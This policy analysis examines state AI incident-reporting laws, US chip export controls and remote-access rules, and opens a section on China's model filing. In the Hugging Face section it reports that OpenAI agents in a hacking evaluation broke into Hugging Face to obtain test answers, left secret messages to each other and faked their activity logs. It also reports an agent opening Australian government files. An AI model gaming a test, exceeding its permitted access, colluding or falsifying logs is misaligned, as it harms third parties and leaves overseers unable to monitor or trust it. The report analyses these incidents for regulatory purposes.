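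The drafters can also argue that disclosure is a start. The Governor of California (2025) said that the state's technology department will recommend updates to the law every year. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since copied much of it, and Illinois added the audit, which suggests that disclosure laws can become stricter as they spread. New York's history suggests the opposite, because the state gave up the ban to align its bill with California's.

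Senator Andrew Gounardes's office (2025) defended the original RAISE bill by asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car without seatbelts or airbags. The comparison suits that bill better than the amended RAISE Act that replaced it, because governments require seatbelts in every car, while the amended Act lets each developer decide which safeguards to promise.

Those who want licences give a similar answer. The company still decides whether to train, despite the commercial pressure that worries Aguirre. And if Scher and colleagues are right that nobody knows where the danger starts, the first clear evidence of it might be a catastrophe. SB 53 concedes part of this by stating that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

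Much of the disagreement is about whether a serious warning would come early enough for legislators to act on it. New York will have taken more than 18 months to get from passing its bill to putting a weaker version into effect, and a developer with 100,000 H100s can reach 10^26 FLOP in one month. But if states wanted to license training after such a warning, New York and Illinois, at least, would already have the definitions, a list of the companies and an office to deal with them.

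## Would incident reports under state law give warning in time?

California, New York and Illinois already require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. But the definition leaves out most of what can go wrong before people get hurt, and a California official has said that it didn't cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The deadlines also run from the day a developer notices a problem, which can be weeks after the event.

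### What counts as a critical safety incident

As Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out, the three laws define the term identically. In the text of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate, it covers four kinds of event:

1. Somebody gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
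2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.
3. "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer relies on. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

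The first three apply only after somebody has been harmed. If a foreign government stole the weights of an unreleased model and nobody got hurt, the developer would have nothing to report under these laws. (The EU's Code of Practice calls for a report within five days if a model copies out its own weights.) Only the deception clause can require a report before harm occurs, and only if several conditions are all met.

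Unfinished models may fall outside the definition too. New York defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model that misbehaves partway through training may not be one yet. If a model training on 100,000 H100s escaped on day 20, its training would have used only about 7 × 10^25 operations. An official could reasonably argue that the legislature must have meant to cover unfinished models, because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. But a developer could point to the words "was trained". California encourages developers to report incidents that involve smaller models but doesn't require it.

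### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

California's reporting duty has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's starts a year later. The California column below uses the statute's text from CounselStack, a legal database.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
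| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who receives 24-hour reports | An appropriate authority, such as the police | The same |
| Access under public records law | None | None |
| First yearly summary | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |

New York's reporting period is shorter than California's and can also start earlier. Suppose a company's lawyers spend six weeks deciding whether an event showed "materially increased" risk. In California, the company could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when the lawyers finished. In New York, the 72 hours would probably have started much earlier, when the company learned the basic facts.

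On a literal reading, the 24-hour rule provides little emergency warning. It applies when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must first meet the definition of such an incident. For example, if a model gets into a hospital's computers and could shut off equipment at any moment, the rule doesn't apply if nobody has been harmed yet and the model hasn't deceived its developer. Most companies would call the police anyway, but the statute doesn't require them to.

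The report can be very short. It has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description of the event and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include logs, the model's test results or what the company will do next. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the victim of an attack could alert the state but might not know whose model was responsible.

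Neither state lets the public see individual reports. In California, the emergency office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office may share them with other government bodies at its discretion. The yearly summaries will contain only anonymised totals and similar information. If California's first summary shows how many incidents the state has reviewed, it will be the first official sign of whether anyone uses the reporting system.

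### Quarterly summaries of internal use

California also collects information on models that the public can't use, even if nothing has gone wrong. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies (quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*). New York has copied the duty, but the state office that receives the summaries must agree to any different schedule.

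This is the closest state law comes to showing the state what unreleased models are doing. A company that uses a new model to write code or run experiments for months before release may have to tell the state about the dangers. For a supporter of a halt, that covers some of what the EU's focus on the market leaves uncertain.

The weak point is the phrase "any assessment". The company summarises its assessments under a framework it wrote, and the reporting section doesn't specify what the company must test or how often. A company that looks carefully and finds something alarming has more to report than one that barely looks. Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting duties tied to risk assessments can encourage companies to assess less, or less rigorously, unless the law sets minimum requirements.

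Three months is also long enough to complete a large training run. The 3 × 10^26 FLOP run in the audit example takes about 87 days, so it could begin just after one summary and end just before the next. The company would have to mention the run only if its risk assessment did.

California's emergency office must also restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". The statute expressly allows the state to share incident reports and whistleblower reports, but it doesn't list the summaries. Officials might have other authority to share one in an emergency, but a cautious office could decide that they don't. New York's Act expressly allows its office to share the summaries. This matters because the federal government is better placed than a state emergency agency to judge a threat to national security.

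### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI turned off its agents' usual safety filters to test how well they could hack, and the agents apparently broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. The attack on Hugging Face itself ran from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, and the public learned of the agents' role on July 21.

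Nobody was injured and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

That answer may have been too quick. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI designed this one to test whether its models could hack inside a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. The Assembly's background paper doesn't settle this, because it describes the reporting duty without mentioning deception.

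In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, but there was better evidence by the end of August. Mission Local reports that METR, a research nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is a clear example of subverting a developer's monitoring.

Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the most difficult to meet. A break-in with limited damage falls far short of mass death. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and these agents carried out such an attack and evaded control. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges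 it endangered the public* (2026), so it would be awkward for the company to argue that the attack showed no increase in risk.

The state's reading was defensible on August 10 but looks weaker after METR's findings. The emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That's true, but this was not an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

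If the attack did qualify and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, SB 53 required a report by August 4, 22 days after the attack ended. New York's rule, had it been in force, would have required one by July 23. No report under SB 53 is publicly known. According to KQED, OpenAI has said it communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that doesn't show whether it used the state's reporting system. Its public announcement came before either deadline and contained more than SB 53 asks for, so a report would have added little in this case unless officials used it to ask for more information.

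### The Australian government portal

The second case took much longer to come out. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on September 10, twelve weeks after the incident.

This incident probably wasn't reportable in California. Opening files doesn't injure anyone, and the deception clause applies only if the agent deceived OpenAI, which hasn't been publicly established. A model can break into somebody else's system without hiding anything from its developer. The sensitivity of the files wouldn't change this, because the clause covers the developer's controls, not the victim's.

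Suppose it had qualified anyway. The deadlines would have depended on when in August OpenAI found out:

| OpenAI learned of it on | California report due | New York report due, had its law applied |
|---|---|---|
| August 1 | August 16 | August 4 |
| August 31 | September 15 | September 3 |

On September 10, OpenAI could therefore still have been within California's deadline, but it would have missed New York's by at least a week. Neither state's law would have required it to tell Australia. No report to California about this case is publicly known.

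Most of the delay came before any deadline could start. OpenAI discovered the event at least 44 days after it happened, whereas moving from California's deadline to New York's would save 12 days. Better monitoring would therefore help more than a shorter deadline, but neither law sets a standard for how closely a developer must watch its models. If a developer monitors poorly and discovers an incident late, its deadline for reporting the incident also moves back.

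OpenAI has since proposed a change along these lines. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked in August for SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. Such monitoring should detect an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and also the Australian one if the files were confidential. But unless California also changes its definition of a critical safety incident, a company could detect an attack promptly and have no duty to report it.

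### Near misses

A halt depends on warning of failures that came close to disaster, and there seem to be many. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If most of these incidents caused no injury, SB 53 would cover them only where the agents had deceived OpenAI and shown an increased risk of catastrophe.

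Companies may also have had near misses that they don't know about. An Anthropic manager told the August hearing that her company found the three break-ins by its models when it reviewed 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's disclosure (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026, transcript). OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find attacks it had missed, which is a strong argument for sharing reports more widely than California does.

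Aviation and nuclear power have had such rules for decades. In the United States, an aircraft operator must immediately notify the federal accident investigator of a flight-control failure or a fire in the air, even if everybody lands safely. A nuclear plant generally has four hours to report an unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor, even if the safety system worked properly. Both industries report specific events, so nobody has to decide first whether an event made catastrophe materially more likely. An AI law could also list specific events, such as a model leaving its test environment, disabling a monitor or using somebody else's password.

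The comparison with aviation is limited because aviation regulators learned which failures tend to come before a crash by studying a great many crashes, and nobody has studied a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. Any list for AI would be partly guesswork and would need frequent changes, which is why Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to revise it. A list that was too long could also overwhelm an office with trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena answer that many events don't need a rapid report, so companies could send the details periodically, after they have dealt with the problem.

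Companies may also become afraid to look for incidents. Bonta's lawsuit relies partly on failures that OpenAI admitted, and the company complains that it has been singled out for a challenge every major lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A rival might conclude that it's safer not to search its logs. American aviation eases this fear with a second, voluntary system, in which pilots and others report mistakes confidentially to NASA and get some protection from penalties. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting AI companies anonymise some reports. Anonymous reports would help others learn from incidents but would be less useful for a halt, because an official can't tell a company to stop without knowing which one lost control of a model.

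### Warnings without an incident

Some of the most important warnings would come from a model's new abilities rather than from accidents. At the same hearing, the Anthropic manager said that two years earlier the company's model had scored close to zero on its cybersecurity tests. By April 2026, its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A model can gain abilities like these without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, in which case the developer has no critical safety incident to report. The state might read about the change in an internal-use summary, if the company had assessed it as a catastrophic risk.

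Automated AI research is even harder to fit into an incident law. If a company's models start doing most of the work of designing their successors, the company will regard this as a success, though for ControlAI it would be one of the clearest reasons to intervene. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between what companies and governments know to widen as AI speeds up the companies' research.

A legislature could require a notice whenever a model passes a set score on agreed tests, or when models do a set share of a company's research without human help. The test-score rule would be easier, since developers already run such tests. The research rule would lead to arguments about what counts as a share of research, like those over what counts as "most domains" in the Sanders–Casar bill. But officials would learn more about the approach of superintelligence from even a rough monthly figure for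 that share than from an injury report.

### Who could act on a warning?

The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and can forward them. SB 53's reporting section doesn't let the office demand logs, enter a laboratory or order a pause. The federal nuclear regulator, by contrast, has its own inspectors at plants and can order a reactor to shut down. Arnold and Llerena argue that if reports stay inside an agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit.

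California has had to use other laws because SB 53 does not provide for court orders. On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and for creating a public nuisance. He is seeking an order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. If a court grants the order, California will have more control over development than SB 53 provides. But Bonta filed the suit four months after the attack, and in his complaint he accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so. No court has ruled on the allegations.

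California may build a faster system. Two days after the lawsuit, the state published recommendations for new AI safety legislation that include ongoing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). These are proposals and don't give the emergency office any new powers.

In early September, the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois acts had already asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact among themselves on the pace of development, with independent checks. They said the pact would not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

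## Are US chip export controls a working form of compute licensing?

The US Commerce Department can refuse someone computing power in advance, which neither the EU's AI Office nor a state emergency agency can do. Anyone who wants to send an advanced AI chip to China needs a licence, and the department can turn the application down. No other rule in force seems to require a government's consent before compute changes hands. The system works as licensing for foreign sales, although it is slow and some chips probably get exported without a licence. But a laboratory in California can buy the same chips without one, and no official has to consider whether a buyer's next training run is safe.

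### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency within the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It ranks chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

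990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP.

An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but its total processing performance (TPP) score is the same. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the main limit at 4,800 TPP, less than a third of an H100's score.

The original October 2022 rules also used the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips as a criterion, so a seller could slow that connection and keep supplying China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that BIS replaced connection speed with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. This catches small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful machine. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to make it harder to route chips to China through other countries.

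The licence applicant is whoever ships the chip, usually Nvidia or AMD. A company abroad that passes chips on to someone else may need a licence too. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security claims authority over them wherever they go, because they depend on American technology. This gives the US government a say over most of the world's best AI chips.

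### What Commerce asks before it agrees

Officials usually presume approval, presume denial, or judge an application case by case. They presumed denial for advanced chips going to China until January 2026. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X there in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra (2026). The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory.

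The new policy, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), allows case-by-case review of chips below 21,000 TPP whose memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay American customers' orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them, and that total shipments of a product to China won't exceed half of what US customers have received. It must also certify that an independent American laboratory will test samples before export and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. The application must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

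A regulator of training could borrow some of these conditions, especially the independent tests and the customer checks. But Chinese companies may buy up to half as many H200s as Americans do, so the limit rises with American purchases and doesn't cap China's computing power at any fixed amount. Applicants for an H200 licence also don't have to discuss the model, whereas applicants for ControlAI's training licence would have to show how they would reduce a model's risks and shut it down.

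BIS can also put a company on its Entity List. A listed company needs a licence for everything covered by US export rules, including much less advanced products, and officials usually presume denial. But a listed company could avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with another name. In September 2025 BIS extended them to any company at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the extension that November after trade talks with China. The suspension was to last until November 10, 2026, as Swanson explains in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

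### The worldwide licence that nobody enforced

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published a much broader system, the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country except eighteen allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany. Most other countries could expect approval up to a national quota, while countries under a US arms embargo could expect refusal, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A company that wanted to build data centres around the world could apply for a single authorisation, but it had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

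The rule also covered closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), anyone sending these weights abroad would have needed a licence if the model took 10^26 operations or more to train. BIS also claimed authority over some models that foreign companies trained abroad on American chips. Stolen or exported weights let another country skip the expensive part of building a frontier model, so a halt would need something like this control.

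As a first phase of a halt, the rule still had large gaps. American companies could train any model at home, and the control on weights applied only when a model left the country. The exception for small orders also let a buyer outside the embargoed countries receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, which can reach 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, in less than six months. BIS considered that number of chips too small to matter for national security.

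The chip industry and several US allies protested. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but BIS announced that month that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The older controls on China and other embargoed countries stayed. BIS didn't formally withdraw the rule until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the control on model weights was withdrawn too. The US government wrote a nearly worldwide licensing system for AI chips and abandoned it within four months, before anyone had to comply. Supporters of a halt can at least conclude that officials know how to draft such a system.

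### Nearly 880,000 chips for China

The public rarely sees export licences, because applications are confidential. But in November 2026, Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to publish the records of Nvidia's and AMD's applications to supply Chinese companies. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that American companies had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips and that BIS had approved 879,868 of them by May 11. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Pentagon classes all three as Chinese military companies, but that designation doesn't by itself prevent a sale.

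The Russian site iXBT gives the most detailed breakdown, in *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026). Of 54 applications, BIS had approved 21, returned nine without a decision and formally denied one, and it was still reviewing the other 23. The nine included all five of Nvidia's requests for sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which covered more than 1.1 million chips for ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba's cloud business. Three-quarters of the chips that companies wanted had no licence, mostly because BIS had not ruled on the applications.

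The approved chips would make an enormous machine. If each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples, then together they do 3.5 × 10^20:

10^27 FLOP ÷ (3.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s) = 2.8 million seconds, or about 33 days.

The chips that BIS approved in one batch of licences could together reach 10^27 FLOP, the level at which Aguirre would ban training, in about a month. That would require putting all of them into one network, and BIS approved them for many separate companies, including several carmakers. But Tencent's 150,000 chips alone would reach that level in a little over six months.

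None of the approved chips had shipped by May 11. Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China, so some may have shipped over the summer. A licence only permits a sale, so a low number of deliveries doesn't show that officials were careful. BIS had already approved the sales, and the buyers, the sellers or the Chinese government could have had reasons for not completing them.

The fee also gives the government a financial incentive to approve exports. If each chip sold for about $31,000, the price of an H100 in 2025, the batch would sell for around $27 billion and bring the Treasury almost $7 billion. Nuclear regulators also charge fees, but these don't amount to a quarter of the reactor's price. A licensing authority for training runs would do better to charge the same fee whether it approved or refused an application.

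### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company doesn't need to own chips to train a model on them. As BIS tightened the controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Many of those chips went into data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies. These companies could apparently use the best chips lawfully this way, even though they weren't allowed to buy them.

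The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that chips are going to an overseas data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company based in China or another embargoed country. The rule was released on November 16, 2026, and took effect three days later. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s, which is between ControlAI's threshold of 100 and Aguirre's of 1,000.

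The exporter can't avoid asking questions, because "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has Chinese customers, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule can also apply long after the sale. Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, buys 5,000 H100s to serve local banks and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a laboratory in Beijing. The data centre then needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get one.

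US chip export controls are probably the closest rules now in force to ControlAI's compute licence, because they apply to people who operate chips and depend on how much computing power those people provide. They also take some account of what the computing is for. Using rented chips to train a model for a Chinese company can require a licence, but systems that recommend products or videos to customers are exempt.

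The threshold still allows substantial training runs. A Chinese company that rents 750 H100s from a single data centre can reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days and 10^25 in about a year. BIS counts the chips in data centres that share workloads as one system, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting one large training run between neighbouring buildings. It could still do several smaller runs in unconnected data centres. Because the rule covers exports and overseas data centres, it apparently doesn't apply to a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

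The legal basis is also uncertain. Export law covers goods, software and technology, and BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, since nothing was shipped to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it this power, apparently assuming it didn't already have it. BIS now argues that its October 2023 rules already banned such rentals. A company facing a penalty for renting out chips in 2024 would have a strong reply, because it could quote the agency's own advice. The rule looks safer for future rentals, because BIS can present it as a condition on the chips themselves, which it has always had the power to control.

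### Two years to list Megaspeed

The system can take a long time to act on a suspicion, as it did with Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to press reports collected in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. At $31,000 a chip, that would pay for nearly 150,000 H100s, about as many chips as BIS approved for Tencent. The true number is probably lower, because the total includes other equipment and some newer chips cost more.

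| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | US authorities begin to investigate Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its sales records |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to the company |
| Late 2025 | Commerce hands the case to the Justice Department |
| October 2026 | The New York Times reports that a former Megaspeed executive was a suspected Chinese intelligence asset |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |

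Nvidia acted more than a year before its regulator did. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times finding that Commerce agents had spent months on the case when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The listing came only after Nvidia's chief executive had briefly lost his job over the scandal. Two years is a long time to decide whether a customer can be trusted, because a company with 150,000 H100s could complete about 18 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in one year.

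The case also doesn't prove that anyone smuggled chips. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion, and Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the agency didn't say diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. Alibaba, which reportedly owns one of the six other companies, called that company's listing erroneous.

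Critics have questioned whether the listing is strong enough. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, noticed that BIS left out a footnote it normally uses to extend a listing to foreign-made goods. The omission matters because most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. BIS told Gulf News, in *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever they were made. That seems right, because a separate rule already gives BIS authority over advanced chips worldwide. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* suggests that less powerful foreign-made chips could still reach the company.

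Other evidence also suggests smuggling, though it doesn't establish how many chips have reached China illegally. The records that Mast published show that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every one of their applications. Yet some of the firms they named to install the chips had already appeared in press reports about diversion, according to the Turkish site Haberler's *Brian Mast, Çin'e 879 binden fazla Nvidia ve AMD çip ihracatı onayını*. Because the rating never varied, it was little help to the officials reviewing the applications. BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and since November it has required a licence for advanced chips going to any of the five.

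### How much leakage matters

Whether the controls work depends on their purpose. If the aim is to keep China behind the United States, BIS can tolerate some smuggling as long as most chips stay out. A halt may need much stricter controls. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to reach the thresholds in the plans, again at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip.

| Chips | 10^22 FLOP (MIRI requires approval) | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI bans training) | 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre bans training) |
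|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (largest unmonitored cluster under MIRI's draft) | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 750 (limit for renting to Chinese companies) | 9 hours | 39 days | 106 years |
| 150,000 (approved for Tencent) | 3 minutes | 5 hours | 6 months |
| 880,000 (all approvals by May 11) | 28 seconds | 47 minutes | 33 days |

Under Aguirre's cap, a few thousand untracked chips hardly matter, because a laboratory would need about 80,000 to reach 10^27 FLOP within a year. They matter a great deal under MIRI's draft, because somebody with 750 smuggled H100s, worth about $23 million, could finish a banned run in under six weeks. That is less than a thousandth of the number of chips that BIS approved for China. Even an export system that caught 99.9% of illegal shipments, which would be exceptional for customs enforcement, might not be good enough. MIRI therefore wants states to gather existing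 chips into monitored facilities as well as control new sales.

### What location checks would add

BIS knows what an exporter reports about a shipment but has no routine way to tell where a chip is a year later. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking for advanced chips sent abroad, or monitoring of the owner's inventory.

One method is the timed reply that Aguirre describes. A trusted computer in Singapore sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. If the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels only about 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go both ways. Mainland China is farther from Singapore than that, so the chip can't be there. A slow answer is weaker evidence, because a bad connection can also cause a delay.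 If a chip doesn't answer at all, officials at least know which owner to ask about it.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group used to say that chip tracking was untested and perhaps technically infeasible. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that customers outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the chips' locations for US government audits (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). This requirement weakens the objection considerably, although an owner who wants to cheat has more opportunity to tamper with software than with a key built into the chip.

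Location checks would have helped with the simplest kind of smuggling, in which chips approved for Malaysia end up in Shenzhen. They wouldn't have shown who was using Megaspeed's computers, because someone in another country can train a model on a chip that stays where it should be. Officials would still need to know who the data centre's customers are. The bill also wouldn't cover chips that never leave the United States, where much of the world's frontier training happens.

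Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it and two other chip bills in the annual defence bill for 2027. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to people who spoke to Eastland. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it hasn't yet passed this one, and the White House could still press for changes.

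Eastland says the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version that would make the ban permanent. The Act's remote-access provisions could matter more in the long run, because they would give BIS clear authority from Congress for the rule it issued in November.

### What an export licence leaves out

The controls don't apply to sales within the United States. A company in Texas can order 100,000 H100s without a licence from BIS because nothing is being exported. Some American purchases abroad are exempt too. In the five newly restricted countries, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, which includes the leading American developers, doesn't need a licence if the supplier reports each transaction.

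Those reports are a modest start on a register of chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says they are due every month and must give the parties, the final destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP) and the quantity. BIS could add them up to estimate how much computing power American companies are building in Malaysia. But the reports record deliveries, and a supplier doesn't have to report again when the chips move or break. They also don't cover data centres in the United States, so BIS couldn't use them to check a notice of a large training run in Virginia.

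BIS has more influence over chips that haven't been made yet. Under the November rule, advanced chip factories must often presume that a chip is a controlled data-centre product if its designer lacks US approval. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers in Israel and elsewhere will face immediate disruption. Scher and colleagues expect to track new chips in much the same way, because few factories can make them. If the United States wanted to register all new AI chips, it could start with the paperwork these factories already have to keep.

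BIS mostly considers who the buyer is, where the chips will go and whether a foreign army might benefit. It doesn't examine what the buyer plans to train. If BIS approves 75,000 H200s for Alibaba, the company doesn't need further permission for a training run of any size. BIS often attaches conditions to licences, and it could plausibly require a foreign data centre to report runs above 10^25 FLOP or refrain from them. It would have to justify such a condition on national security grounds, which shouldn't be difficult, since it already cites weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as reasons for the remote-access rule.

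The deeper difference is the law's purpose. BIS justified the H200 policy as necessary to maintain America's "technological superiority" and secure the benefits of US leadership in AI. The condition that protects American customers' orders follows from that aim. If officials block a chip's export to China, Nvidia will probably sell it to someone else, quite possibly an American laboratory trying to build superintelligence. The refusal changes who trains the next model but may not reduce the total amount of training. People who want the United States to win an AI race would say the controls are working as they should.

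Supporters of a halt have reasons both to like and to dislike export controls. MIRI's draft treaty uses them against countries that stay outside the agreement, and slowing China down would give American leaders less reason to fear falling behind during a pause. But the draft also depends on China as a founding partner. The United States has used its control over chips to hold Chinese companies back for four years, and Chinese leaders might reasonably wonder whether a worldwide licensing system run partly by the same US officials would have a different aim.

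## What does China's model filing control?

China also has an approval system for AI, which applies to domestic companies. Anyone who wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and wait for approval. Neither the EU nor any US state can block a finished model before release in this way. But the system barely regulates training, because a company can build a model of any size and use it in-house without filing anything.

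### Two filings and a registration

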